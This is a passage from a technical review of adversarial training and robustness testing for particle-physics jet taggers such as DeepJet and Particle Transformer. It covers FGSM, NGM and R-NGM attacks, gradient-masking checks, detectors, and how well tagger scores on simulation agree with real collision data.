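$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-m+\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i|w_i|\big)\Big).$$

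Suppose an input is independent of the others within each class, and its average is $+\mu$ for bottom jets and $-\mu$ for light jets. Raising its weight from zero adds $\mu$ to the average margin per unit of weight, but the attack subtracts $\varepsilon$ per unit, as it does for every input. If $\mu$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the best weight is zero.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this removes only inputs whose averages in the two classes differ by less than 0.02 standard deviations. The nearly useless input in the three-input example, whose weight is 0.02, would be right at this limit if both classes were Gaussian. Removing such inputs reduces accuracy only slightly, whereas if they are kept, shifts in many of them can add up to a large change in the score.

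A deep network can also keep its loss nearly constant close to each training jet and let the prediction change further away, where there are few jets. Stein and colleagues think this happened. Their evidence is the attack of size 0.1 described earlier. It mostly moved the track displacements of bottom and light jets in opposite directions when they attacked the nominal tagger, but about equally in both directions for each flavour when they attacked the adversarially trained one. They compare this to flipping a coin. If the loss is flat, no direction is clearly worse than the others, so the sign of the gradient is close to random.

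Symmetric histograms are only indirect evidence, since each jet could still have a steep gradient in a direction that varies from jet to jet. In the 2023 follow-up, Stein therefore examined the loss itself around one randomly chosen jet that neither tagger had trained on. Stein varied the jet's transverse momentum and pseudorapidity (a measure of its angle to the beam) by up to half a standard deviation either way, and recalculated the loss of both taggers at each point on a 500 by 500 grid. The nominal tagger's loss changed with both inputs, while the adversarially trained tagger's loss hardly changed with pseudorapidity.

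It was also generally higher. Flatness alone is of little use, because a tagger that gave every jet the same probabilities would have a perfectly flat loss. The scan covers only one jet, a range 50 times the attack size used in training, and two inputs that the weighting had made similar for all flavours. A scan over track displacements for many jets would be more convincing.

Stein suggests measuring flatness in more dimensions and adding it to the training loss. The extra term would be an adjustable weight times the largest relative rise in the cross-entropy when the inputs move by up to half a standard deviation. Finding that rise would still require a search, so this method would not take less computation than adversarial training. Stein also suggests replacing the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its length, which is the R-NGM step.

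### What went wrong on larger networks

Training on FGSM jets worked less well for the taggers that CMS uses. De Moor reports that DeepJet became more robust to FGSM but did worse on nominal jets than the same network after nominal training. The small tagger had not shown this loss.

Part of the reason may be the number of inputs. If every input moves by 0.01, the total length of the shift is 0.25 for DeepJet's 613 inputs and 0.14 for the smaller tagger's 184. De Moor blames FGSM's equal treatment of all inputs and the loss, which used only perturbed jets and did nothing to preserve performance on nominal ones.

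Particle Transformer, a more powerful network, failed completely. It treats a jet as a set of particles and also uses quantities calculated for pairs of them. De Moor attributes the failure to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on a one-step attack suddenly reaches almost 100% accuracy against that attack while its robustness to other attacks collapses. Researchers first saw this effect in image classifiers.

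This can happen because FGSM looks at only one point. Suppose the loss of a jet rises by

$$h\cdot4t(1-t)$$

when we move it a fraction $t$ of the way along the FGSM step. The gradient at the start points along the step, so the attack goes all the way to $t=1$, where the loss is back at its nominal value. Halfway there, it is higher by $h$. Training evaluates only the endpoint, so nothing in the training loss stops $h$ from growing. Evaluating the loss at half the attack size on a few validation batches would reveal this cheaply.

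Particle Transformer also lost accuracy on nominal jets. De Moor notes that image classifiers behave differently, so the cause may not be quite the same. Changing the attack size and the learning rate did not help.

### Training Particle Transformer with NGM and R-NGM

De Moor then trained Particle Transformer with the alternating schedule, once with NGM and once with R-NGM. As Stein had argued, shifts that depend on the size of the gradient are harder for the network to predict than the fixed steps of FGSM.

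The networks trained for 30 epochs in batches of 512 jets. Nominal training took about a day, so the alternating schedule would take one and a half to two days by the estimate above. Without the optimised software that De Moor used, each training run would have taken three to four days longer.

On nominal jets, both adversarially trained networks performed as well as the nominal one. When De Moor attacked the three networks with FGSM, NGM and R-NGM, the two adversarially trained networks did better than the nominal one against every attack. Training with R-NGM gave the best results overall, and it matched or slightly beat NGM training even against NGM attacks.

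The input gradients also became smaller in most cases. These are their mean lengths on the test jets:

| Training | Charged particles | Neutral particles | Secondary vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.0588 | 0.0103 | 0.0013 |
| NGM | 0.0110 | 0.0152 | 0.0006 |
| R-NGM | 0.0059 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |

After R-NGM training, the gradient for charged particles was a tenth as large as after nominal training. This supports the flat-loss explanation better than the scan of one jet, because it is averaged over the whole test sample. The exception is NGM, which made the network more sensitive to neutral particles. De Moor suspects that the spreads NGM uses to scale its shifts are poorly suited to these inputs. Small gradients can also be misleading, because training can make a network's weaknesses harder for gradient-based attacks to find without removing them. The next section explains how to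 test for this.

The equal performance on nominal jets was a condition of how the attack size was chosen. De Moor searched for the largest size that did not reduce nominal performance, and found 0.01 for NGM and 0.002 for R-NGM. The R-NGM step is also very short. For a tagger with 613 inputs, an FGSM step of 0.01 would be more than 100 times as long. De Moor acknowledges that choosing the size this way may limit the robustness, and suggests basing the size on the mismodelling of important inputs such as track displacements. This would probably reduce nominal accuracy somewhat, but could be worthwhile if it also reduced the disagreement with real data.

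It is also unclear whether the new attacks or the new loss prevented the collapse. De Moor shows no results for FGSM with the alternating schedule. However, CMS trained another version of Particle Transformer, RobustParT, with NGM but without the mixed loss, and it did not collapse. In simulated top-quark events, at a threshold that lets 1% of charm jets pass, RobustParT identified 63.8% of bottom jets, compared with 59.2% for DeepJet. This suggests that changing the attack was enough to avoid the collapse, and that the mixed loss mainly protects nominal performance. Confirming this would require training the same network on the same jets with each combination of attack and loss.

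UParT, the successor of RobustParT, uses R-NGM and the mixed loss. It has six layers and was trained on about 30 million jets. It estimates the jet's flavour and a correction to the jet's energy. The attack uses only the gradient of the classification loss, and the tying term covers only the class probabilities, so training does not search for perturbations that would worsen the energy estimate. The largest attack size that did not reduce UParT's nominal performance was 0.001, half the value for Particle Transformer, so an attack size that works for one network may be too large for another.

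### When perturbed events improve nominal accuracy

So far, training on perturbed events has at best left accuracy on nominal simulation unchanged. If the training sample is small, though, perturbed events can raise accuracy on nominal events as well, because they act as additional training data.

Bechtle and colleagues tested this by cutting the training set for the Higgs task from about 150,000 events to 5,000. They trained a classifier on the small set, attacked it with CONSERVAttack on the same events, added the perturbed events to the set, and retrained from scratch. This at most doubled the training set. The AUC on nominal test events rose in all ten runs, by about one percentage point on average. They also report an improvement on the top-versus-W task, with 70,000 training events instead of about 280,000.

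Bechtle and colleagues did not compare adversarial training with adding randomly perturbed events, so some of the gain may come from additional variation of any kind. The sample also can't be too small, because CONSERVAttack needs enough events to preserve the histograms. They expect larger gains on complex tasks that need much more data. But experiments can usually simulate more events, and the small flavour tagger, with more than 8 million training jets, performed no better on nominal jets.

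The study that introduced the shuffle attack, RDSA, did include comparisons. Flek and colleagues reduced the training sets for six tasks and doubled them again with RDSA, with the gradient-based attack LowProFool, or with one of two networks that generate synthetic data, CTGAN and TVAE. The results varied a lot:

| Task | Network parameters | Effect on AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Top against W jets | 59,263 | RDSA helped about as much as CTGAN, and LowProFool did not help |
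| Deaths in intensive care | 65,093 | RDSA gave a small gain, and LowProFool a larger one |
| Human activities | 82,902 | RDSA and LowProFool both beat the synthetic data |
| Handwritten digits | 111,514 | RDSA and LowProFool both beat the synthetic data |
| Rain in Australia | 1,421 | Almost all methods made it worse |
| Invisible Higgs decays | 210 | Almost all methods made it worse |

The two tasks where adversarial training failed used by far the smallest networks. They also had very little data left (1,396 events for rain and 1,000 for Higgs). A network with 210 parameters may be unable to fit both the original events and the altered ones. The synthetic data mostly hurt these tasks too, so the problem is not specific to adversarial events.

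RDSA has an additional problem, which is that the labels of its events may no longer be correct. Take the two-variable example with 300 bottom jets and 300 light jets. The product $x_1x_2$ is positive for 200 of the bottom jets, and the tagger gets these right. RDSA adds a copy of each with a negative product, still labelled as bottom. There are now 200 bottom jets with a positive product and 300 with a negative one. For light jets, RDSA adds 150 copies with a positive product, which makes 300 positive and 150 negative. A classifier that judges by the sign of the product would now learn the reverse of the correct rule for nominal jets. (In this contrived example the real bottom jets happen to follow the reversed rule, but nothing in the simulation would tell us so.)

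Shuffling ten of 87 inputs leaves most of the information about the class intact, so the label is usually still right, but shuffling even a few of eight inputs can remove most of that information. It is therefore worth checking that perturbed events still resemble their own class before training on them. Limits based on measurement uncertainty largely ensure this by keeping each event close to its original values.

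### Attacks on weights instead of inputs

If a flat loss is what makes a classifier robust, we could also flatten it with respect to the weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does this by attacking the weights. In the version that Rothen and colleagues used, each training step first moves every weight in the direction that raises the loss,

$$\theta'=\theta+\rho\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\theta L),$$

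then calculates the gradient at $\theta'$ and uses it to update the original weights $\theta$. The inputs stay nominal. Like FGSM training, this takes two passes per step. A variant called SSAM-D perturbs only some of the weights, half of them in this study, and regularly changes the selection.

Rothen and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish ordinary jets from jets produced by Higgs bosons decaying to two bottom quarks. They had 500,000 jets per class from each of two simulators, Pythia and Herwig, which use different approximations for the parton shower. They limited every training run to 24 hours and chose the attack sizes using only the simulator they trained on.

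When Rothen and colleagues tested on that same simulator, the differences were small. FGSM training was slightly worse than nominal training on average, and SSAM-D was slightly better. PGD training also beat nominal training, which they take as a sign that the nominal classifier had overfitted.

The differences were larger when they tested on the other simulator. The rejection in the table is the number of background jets per background jet that passes, at a threshold that keeps 85% of the signal:

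| Training | Pythia to Herwig, AUC | Pythia to Herwig, rejection | Herwig to Pythia, AUC | Herwig to Pythia, rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.953 | 11.3 | 0.965 | 15.0 |
| SAM | 0.962 | 13.8 | 0.968 | 15.6 |
| SSAM-D | 0.963 | 14.2 | 0.968 | 16.3 |
| FGSM | 0.957 | 11.5 | 0.971 | 17.5 |
| PGD | 0.962 | 13.8 | 0.975 | 20.7 |
| Nominal, trained on the test simulator | 0.974 | 21.2 | 0.978 | 24.2 |

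PGD closed 46% of the gap in AUC in one direction and 76% in the other. It beat FGSM in both directions, so the extra search steps were worthwhile for this small network. AUC varies by 0.001 to 0.004 between training runs, so SAM's gain of 0.003 from Herwig to Pythia could be due to chance.

Compared with attacks on inputs, attacks on weights did better when the training used Pythia and worse when it used Herwig. Rothen and colleagues attribute this partly to the jet mass. Its distribution differs between the simulators, and the scores of classifiers trained on perturbed inputs depend more on the mass.

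They also measured the curvature of the loss, using the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). To keep the calculation manageable, they included only the inputs of the five leading particles and the weights of the last layer. For Higgs jets in Pythia, PGD training lowered the curvature in the inputs from 0.84 to 0.056 but raised it in the weights from 0.31 to 0.72. SAM lowered the curvature in the weights from 0.31 to 0.11 and left it almost unchanged in the inputs, at 0.82.

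A loss that is flat in one space can therefore be sharp in the other. Classifiers of both kinds transferred better to the other simulator, so flatness in the inputs cannot fully explain the improvement. The difference between the two kinds of flatness also fits De Moor's experience that private first attempts with SAM did not make the CMS tagger substantially more robust. Since the two kinds of attack flatten the loss in different spaces, an obvious next experiment is to perturb the inputs and the weights in the same training step, which would require one more pass.

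## Testing robustness in simulation without being misled

If an attack barely lowers a classifier's AUC, either the classifier is robust or the attack was too weak. Finding a damaging perturbation doesn't prove that there is no worse one, so Nachman and Shimmin describe the damage from an attack as a "lower bound for the upper bound". If the strongest attack tried lowers the AUC by 0.02, the worst allowed perturbation lowers it by at least 0.02, and possibly by much more.

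After adversarial training, a weak attack is a more likely explanation for apparent robustness, because the classifier may have learned to resist only one particular attack. This has happened often in computer vision. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) showed that 13 published defences were less robust than reported when tested with attacks designed for each of them.

### A test procedure

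Robustness is best compared between classifiers that perform equally well on nominal simulation. A tagger that gave every jet the same score would be unaffected by any attack, but its AUC would always be 0.5. If the classifiers can't be matched exactly, one option is to save several versions of each during training and compare those with the same nominal AUC.

The next step is to run the attack separately on each classifier, as Stein and colleagues did in *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training*, because a perturbation that badly degrades one may be harmless to another.

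Stein and colleagues also checked for label leaking, where an adversarially trained network does better on perturbed jets than on nominal ones, and found no sign of it. Label leaking can happen because FGSM uses the correct label to choose the shifts, so the shifts contain information about the label that a network can learn to use.

The tests should include attacks that were not used in training, and at least one of these should take many steps. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence for image classifiers that kept 48% accuracy against PGD with 10 steps but 0% with 100 steps.

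Random changes of the same size are a useful comparison. If they do as much damage as the attack, the attack's search for harmful changes has failed. They are also closer to ordinary mismodelling, since a simulator's errors do not follow a network's gradients. Nachman and Shimmin included random shifts in their tests of both FGSM and the learned mapping. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that an image classifier's errors under noise and under attack have the same origin, so a defence should improve both. For a fair comparison with FGSM, each input should move by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random, because shifts drawn uniformly between these limits have a root mean square of only $0.58\,\varepsilon$.

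The whole test is also worth repeating on several networks trained from different random starting weights, with one set of jets for choosing settings and another for the final result.

### Cross-tests of Particle Transformer

De Moor followed much of this procedure with the three versions of Particle Transformer from the previous section, where R-NGM training gave the best results overall. De Moor attacked each network using its own gradients, and the ranking was the same for charm tagging as for bottom tagging. The FGSM test is the most informative because neither adversarially trained network had FGSM jets in its training data. FGSM training had collapsed, so there was no FGSM-trained network for comparison.

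All three attacks take a single step based on the same gradient, though, so they could all miss a steep rise in the loss slightly further away or in a slightly different direction. De Moor lists this reliance on a linear approximation as a limitation and suggests attacks that use second derivatives. A multi-step test would be simpler. Training with PGD required more compute than De Moor had, but testing 10,000 jets with 100 steps each takes only a million forward-backward passes, the same number as ordinary training on a million jets.

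### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients if they are useless for finding harmful perturbations, although such perturbations exist. Attacks that follow the gradients then fail, and the network seems robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that 7 of the 9 defences they examined relied on this effect. They distinguish three causes:

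- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because a step in the calculation has no usable derivative or is numerically unstable. Finding secondary vertices inside the network would be an example in flavour tagging.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from one evaluation to the next because the network uses random numbers when it makes predictions.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** are too small or too large to use.

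Even the choice of loss can make gradients vanish. Stein and colleagues trained with a focal loss, which gives almost no weight to jets the tagger gets right. By the author's estimate, if the probability for the true flavour is above about 0.98, the gradient of this loss is so small that it rounds to zero in single precision. FGSM would then leave the jet unchanged. A tagger trained with this loss may rarely be that confident, but counting the unchanged jets is easy. Using the ordinary cross-entropy or the logits for the attack avoids the problem.

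Athalye and colleagues' work led to five common checks for masking. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) applied them to an image classifier:

| Check | Expected without masking | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One step or many | Many steps do more damage | 76.8% after 1 step, 44.8% after 40 |
| Another network's gradients or its own | Its own do more damage | 70.1% with another network's, 44.8% with its own |
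| No limit on the attack size | The attack always succeeds | 0% |
| Random search | It finds nothing that the attack missed | No further errors in 100,000 random tries per image |
| Doubling the attack size three times | Damage keeps growing | 44.8%, 26.6%, 14.7%, 8.1% |

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds that taking more steps within an attack should also increase the damage.

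De Moor was concerned about masking because R-NGM training had reduced the gradients for charged particles to a tenth of their nominal length. NGM and R-NGM divide by the gradient's length, so a small gradient does not shorten their steps, but it could still point in a useless direction. De Moor therefore made perturbations with the nominal network's gradients and tested the two adversarially trained networks on them.

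De Moor calls this a black-box attack. It is also a grey-box attack, meaning that it uses the target's design and training data but not its trained weights. If the adversarially trained networks had masked their gradients, the transferred perturbations should have done more damage than white-box ones, which use the target's own gradients. The transferred perturbations did less damage, and both networks also did much better than the nominal network did under its own attack. De Moor concludes that the robustness was not due to masking.

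This is good evidence against severe masking, but perturbations made for the nominal network may be less effective against networks trained differently. A second R-NGM network, trained from other starting weights, would be a better source of perturbations. The comparison with the nominal network is also uneven, because only that network faced perturbations made from its own gradients.

Passing the usual checks does not prove robustness either. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample showing that the five checks are not conclusive. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that completely ineffective defences could satisfy its whole checklist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, which is a reason to report the gap between white-box and transferred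 results instead of a simple pass.

In particle physics, it is best to drop all realism constraints for the one check that puts no limit on perturbation size. An attack that must keep counts and default values fixed can't turn a jet without a secondary vertex into a typical bottom jet, so even a perfect search may fail to get some jets misclassified.

Such results can be hard to interpret. When Flek and colleagues ran MiniFool on DeepJet with artificially large uncertainties, the AUC levelled off at 0.752. They describe this as the limit of the degradation, but it probably reflects the attack's search, which had few iterations per jet and corrected some of the tagger's mistakes. An attack free to change every input could make bottom jets look like light ones and vice versa, which would push the AUC far below 0.5.

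### Fragility and training time

Nachman and Shimmin found that a network can become more fragile the longer it trains. When they stopped training the particle-level network as soon as it performed as well as the summary network, their learned mapping did almost no damage. They suspect that the extra information the network learns later is more sensitive to small shifts. The trend had exceptions, which they attributed to the random starting weights.

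The epoch-by-epoch test by Stein and colleagues, described in the previous section, shows the same pattern for the nominal tagger. The gap between nominal and perturbed AUC was smallest after only a few epochs. The perturbed AUC itself was also lower for later versions, which matters because a small gap alone could simply mean that the tagger had not yet learned much.

Results for image classifiers are more mixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training past the point of lowest test loss can still improve accuracy but makes networks significantly more vulnerable to attack. In *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020), the success rate of PGD attacks rose early in training and then stayed fairly constant, so stopping slightly early would have gained little.

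Adversarial training can also run for too long. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), the error rate on perturbed test images rose from a low of 43.2% to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. Stopping at the lowest test error was enough to match TRADES, the more elaborate method that inspired De Moor's tying term.

Stopping training very early is a poor defence if the aim is sensitivity. In Nachman and Shimmin's search, the fully trained network improved the significance by a factor of about 2.5 in nominal simulation and 1.9 under attack. A network stopped when it matched the summary network's performance would reach only about 1.5, even without an attack, but its real sensitivity would be close to the expected one. This matters in a search for a hypothetical particle, where no one can measure the signal efficiency.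 In flavour tagging, scale factors can correct the predicted efficiency, so giving up that much performance makes little sense.

Stopping a little early is more reasonable and takes no extra training. An early-stopped nominal tagger is also a useful baseline, because the extra computation for adversarial training is justified only if it produces a tagger more robust than a nominal one stopped at the same nominal AUC.

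### Two defences against CONSERVAttack

Bechtle and colleagues tested two defences on the Higgs task. One was adversarial training with a growing set of perturbed events, described in the previous section. The other was a detector, a second network trained to distinguish perturbed events from nominal ones.

The researchers found it very hard to make networks robust to white-box attacks, so they used grey-box attacks for both tests. They argue that these are also more realistic, since errors in a simulator don't depend on the classifier's weights. They trained ten networks with the same design but different starting weights, ran CONSERVAttack on each, and tested every network on the perturbed events from the other runs. For adversarial training, they also included the events from the network's own run, which slightly raised the average.

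| Defence | Fooling ratio |
|---|---|
| None | About 0.7 |
| Adversarial training, average over ten rounds | About 0.2 |
| Adversarial training, best round of each run | About 0.15 |
| Detector | 0.05–0.08 |

The fooling ratio of 0.7 without a defence shows that separately trained networks share most of their weaknesses. The other figures are harder to interpret because Bechtle and colleagues made all the perturbed test events for the original classifiers. They did not run the attack again on the retrained classifiers or try to evade the detector. The results show that the defences work against perturbations from a known attack on known networks, but not how easily a new search for perturbations would succeed.

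Retraining could have lowered the fooling ratio in two ways. The classifier may have learned to rely on features that CONSERVAttack cannot easily change, or it may have learned to recognise the traces of the attack and correct for them. The second is plausible because the detector, a network of the same design, can recognise such traces. A classifier that had learned only to correct for these traces would gain no protection against a simulator error that left different ones.

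A better test would run CONSERVAttack on each retrained classifier and exchange the new events between runs. The attack would still be grey-box, but it would target the defended networks. Testing the same classifiers with a different attack, such as the one with uncertainty limits, would show whether they had learned more than the traces CONSERVAttack leaves.

The 0.15 figure is also too favourable, because Bechtle and colleagues chose the best round by its result on the test events. Suppose the ten rounds were equally good and their measured fooling ratios differed only by chance, with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest of ten such values is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so choosing it would lower the result to about 0.15. The rounds were probably not equally good, because later ones had more training events, but the average of 0.20 is the safer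 figure. It would be fair to choose the round using separate validation events, perturbed with other attack settings.

#### What the detector can and cannot catch

The detector removes events that look perturbed, but it does not make the classifier itself more robust. The corrected fooling ratio counts only perturbed events that fool the classifier and escape the detector. If the ratio was initially about 0.7, a drop to 0.05–0.08 means the detector caught about nine in ten of the successful perturbations.

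It also removes some nominal events. Bechtle and colleagues expect this to have little effect because their detectors were much better than guessing, but the loss can be considerable. In their example with a ring around a cluster, the detector caught 57% of the perturbed events and lowered the fooling ratio from 0.354 to 0.153, but also rejected 21% of the nominal events. On the top-versus-W task, the detector kept about 80% of nominal simulated events at strict thresholds. A search that lost 20% of both signal and background would lose about 11% of its significance, since $0.8/\sqrt{0.8}\approx0.89$.

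On the same task, more nominal events than expected were wrongly flagged by two, three or four of ten separately trained detectors. Bechtle and colleagues take this as a sign that some nominal events systematically resemble perturbed ones. However, their calculation of the expected number assumes that every nominal event is equally likely to be flagged. Some events are harder than others for any classifier, so we would expect more repeated mistakes than that anyway.

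A detector also needs enough training data. With only 2,500 perturbed training events, the detectors on the Higgs task caught far fewer perturbations, and their AUC rose as the training sample grew. If a second classifier cannot distinguish nominal from perturbed events, as in the test with an AUC of 0.495 described earlier, it may have had too little training data. With equally small samples, detectors did almost equally well against the versions of CONSERVAttack based on distance correlation and linear correlation, so preserving nonlinear dependence did not hide the perturbations.

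Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ could be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of size $\varepsilon/2$, although the classifier would be too slow to use. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed results would imply a classifier far more robust than any known. The proof does not apply directly to CONSERVAttack, which has no fixed limit on perturbation size, but it is still a reason to put very good detection results through a harder test.

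In such a test, the attack should try to fool both networks. If $d$ is the detector's probability that an event is perturbed, CONSERVAttack could choose the candidate with the smallest

$$\alpha D_{\mathrm{JS}}+\beta\Delta_F+\gamma d,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly the attack avoids detection. Pintor and colleagues report how much this kind of change can matter. An image classifier with an extra class for perturbed inputs had an accuracy of 75% under the original attack. It fell to 3% when the attack took more steps and avoided the extra class.

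### Warning signs

Pintor and colleagues list six ways in which an attack can fail and a measurable sign for each. They corrected the attacks on seven image defences, using 100 test images for each. Accuracies that had been between 32% and 95% fell to 9% or less. One of the failures was a flaw in the PGD code of four widely used software libraries, which returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the network. Pintor and colleagues stress that an attack may still be too weak when none of the six signs appears. The table combines their list with the problems described above:

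| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Some jets do not move, or their gradients are zero or invalid | Saturated loss, or a step without a usable derivative | Attack the logits, or replace the step with a smooth approximation |
| The loss changes by 10% or more under tiny random shifts | Randomness in the network, or a very uneven loss | Average the gradient over many random shifts |
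| The last ten steps still account for 1% or more of the total change in loss | Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size | Take more steps and adjust their size |
| The search passes through a misclassified jet but returns a correctly classified one | The software keeps the last point | Keep the most harmful point |
| One step does more damage than many | Gradient masking, or badly chosen step sizes | Try other step sizes and random starting points |
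| Transferred perturbations do more damage than white-box ones | Gradient masking | Use the transferred result, and improve the white-box attack |
| Random shifts do as much damage as the attack | Gradient masking, or an error in the code | Check that each step raises the loss |
| Damage levels off as the attack size grows | A search stuck at a local maximum, or inputs that must stay fixed | Change the attack's loss, and repeat without realism constraints |
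| The AUC is higher on perturbed jets than on nominal ones | Label leaking | Test with an attack that does not use the correct label |
| Accuracy is near 100% against the training attack but low against others | Catastrophic overfitting | Change the training attack, and test at smaller attack sizes |
| A defence works only against perturbations made without it | An attack that ignores the defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
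| The fooling ratio is low, but so is the nominal AUC | A classifier that has learned too little | Compare at equal nominal AUC |
| The best epoch or round looks much better than the average | Selection on the test events | Select on separate validation events |

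## Checking whether the training helps on real data

The tests so far used an attack or a second simulator in place of the real mismodelling. Experiments need a tagger whose scores on real jets match the simulation's predictions and which still separates jet types as well. In the most direct test, CMS researchers trained DeepJet with and without adversarial training and applied both versions to real collisions. With adversarial training, data and simulation agreed much better for light jets, but the results for charm and bottom jets were mixed.

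### How robustness could carry over

Let $s(x)$ be the classifier's score and $\delta$ the simulator's error in the inputs of one jet. If the error is small, it changes the score by about

$$\nabla_x s\cdot\delta=\lVert\nabla_x s\rVert_2\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradient and the error. R-NGM, the attack that steps along the gradient, produces the worst case, in which $\cos\varphi$ is 1 or −1. A real error usually has a much smaller cosine. Adversarial training tends to shorten the gradient, which reduces the effect of an error if the angle stays the same. But training can also turn the gradient towards the error.

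The classifier in the three-input example had weights of 2, 1 and 0.02. Suppose adversarial training changes them to 1.2, 1.2 and 0. With an attack size of 0.1, FGSM then lowers $z$ by 0.24 instead of 0.302, and R-NGM lowers it by 0.170 instead of 0.224, so the new classifier is more robust to both attacks. If the simulator's only error is a shift of 0.1 in the strong input, $z$ changes by 0.12 instead of 0.20, and simulation and data agree better. But if the shift is in the middling input, $z$ changes by 0.12 instead of 0.10, and they agree less well.

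Real data give some indication of how well the attacks match actual errors. The CMS Collaboration's *Run 3 commissioning results of heavy-flavor jet tagging at √s=13.6 TeV* (2024) compares simulation with collisions from 2022 and 2023 in five selections, some rich in bottom or charm jets and others in light jets. In all five, the peak of the track displacement distribution was shifted between data and simulation, which CMS attributes to imperfect tracking calibration. FGSM does not reproduce this error well, because in the test described earlier it mostly moved the displacements of bottom and light jets in opposite directions. Training on FGSM jets could still help if it makes the tagger less sensitive to small displacement errors in general.

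### DeepJet with and without adversarial training

Stein trained one version of DeepJet nominally and the other on FGSM jets, with an attack size of 0.01 scaled to the spread of each input. DeepJet's class probabilities give separate scores for telling bottom from light jets, charm from bottom jets and charm from light jets. The AUC in simulation was:

| Score | Nominal jets, nominal training | Nominal jets, adversarial training | Attacked jets, nominal training | Attacked jets, adversarial training |
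|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom against light | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Charm against bottom | 0.897 | 0.884 | 0.722 | 0.817 |
| Charm against light | 0.774 | 0.763 | 0.577 | 0.649 |

Adversarial training reduced the damage from the attack by 42–62%. It lowered AUC by 0.003 for separating bottom jets from light jets and by 0.011–0.013 for the two charm scores.

Stein then applied both versions to collisions recorded in 2017, without perturbing any inputs or applying scale factors. There were three selections:

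- **Light jets:** two muons of opposite charge whose combined mass is close to that of the Z boson, and at least one jet.
- **Charm jets:** a lepton and missing energy from a W boson, and a jet that contains a muon. A W boson and a charm quark produced together have opposite charges, so physicists subtract events in which the lepton and the muon have the same charge. This removes most backgrounds that produce both combinations equally often.
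- **Bottom jets:** a W boson that decays to a lepton, a jet that contains a muon, and further jets.

To measure agreement, Stein compared the histograms of each score in data and simulation using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance used for CONSERVAttack. With natural logarithms, a divergence of $D$ corresponds to a typical difference of $\sqrt{8D}$ per bin. The last two columns use this conversion:

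| Selection | Score | Divergence × 10,000, nominal | Divergence × 10,000, adversarial | Difference per bin, nominal | Difference per bin, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Bottom against light | 3.6 | 0.6 | 5.4% | 2.2% |
| Light | Charm against bottom | 3.5 | 0.6 | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| Light | Charm against light | 9.5 | 4.7 | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| Charm | Bottom against light | 26.3 | 18.9 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
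| Charm | Charm against bottom | 23.5 | 30.7 | 13.7% | 15.7% |
| Charm | Charm against light | 22.6 | 17.7 | 13.5% | 11.9% |
| Bottom | Bottom against light | 35.1 | 33.3 | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| Bottom | Charm against bottom | 25.3 | 30.1 | 14.2% | 15.5% |
| Bottom | Charm against light | 48.2 | 29.2 | 19.6% | 15.3% |

Agreement improved in seven of nine cases. The two exceptions both involve the score for charm against bottom jets.

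The divergence does not show the direction of a disagreement, so Stein looked more closely at one of the exceptions. In the charm selection, the nominal version gave high charm-against-bottom scores to fewer real jets than simulated ones. With adversarial training, more real charm jets than simulated ones passed a threshold. Stein interprets this as better generalisation to data, but also describes the attack size as close to an overcorrection for charm jets. Whether the tagger separates the flavours better on real data depends on how many real bottom jets pass the same threshold. The scale factor still needs to be measured, whether it is above or below 1.

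### How much the DeepJet result shows

Stein gives no uncertainties for the divergences. If adversarial training had no effect and each case were an independent coin flip, there would be a 9% chance that at least seven of the nine improved. But the cases are not independent, because the three scores come from the same network outputs. The 5% gain for bottom against light jets in the bottom selection could easily be due to chance.

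The improvement for light jets is more convincing because two of the three divergences fell by more than 80%. With 50 bins, 100,000 real jets and a much larger simulated sample, chance alone would give a divergence of about 0.00006. The value after adversarial training is the same, so a sample of that size could hardly show better agreement.

Some of the improvement could come from the model separating jet types less well. This is unlikely to explain the light-jet result for the bottom-against-light score, where the AUC fell by only 0.003, but it is harder to rule out for the charm scores. Comparing the adversarially trained model with a nominally trained one stopped early at the same AUC would help test this.

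Each selection also contains a mixture of flavours, which the simulation may predict incorrectly. Suppose a threshold accepts 70% of bottom jets and 1% of light jets, and the sample contains 80% bottom jets in simulation but 76% in reality. Then 56.2% of simulated jets pass but only 53.4% of real ones, a relative difference of 5% even if every jet is simulated perfectly. Adversarial training cannot correct this, and the disagreement is larger for a tagger that separates flavours better.

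Since real mismodelling is unlikely to follow the steepest gradient, the improvement probably comes from a flatter loss.

Stein suggests choosing a separate attack size for each flavour, because a size of 0.01 worked almost perfectly for light jets but less well for the others. If analysts choose these sizes by comparing scores with real data, they should test the result on a different data-taking period. Otherwise the improved agreement could partly reflect fluctuations in the data used to choose the sizes.

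### The transformer taggers that followed

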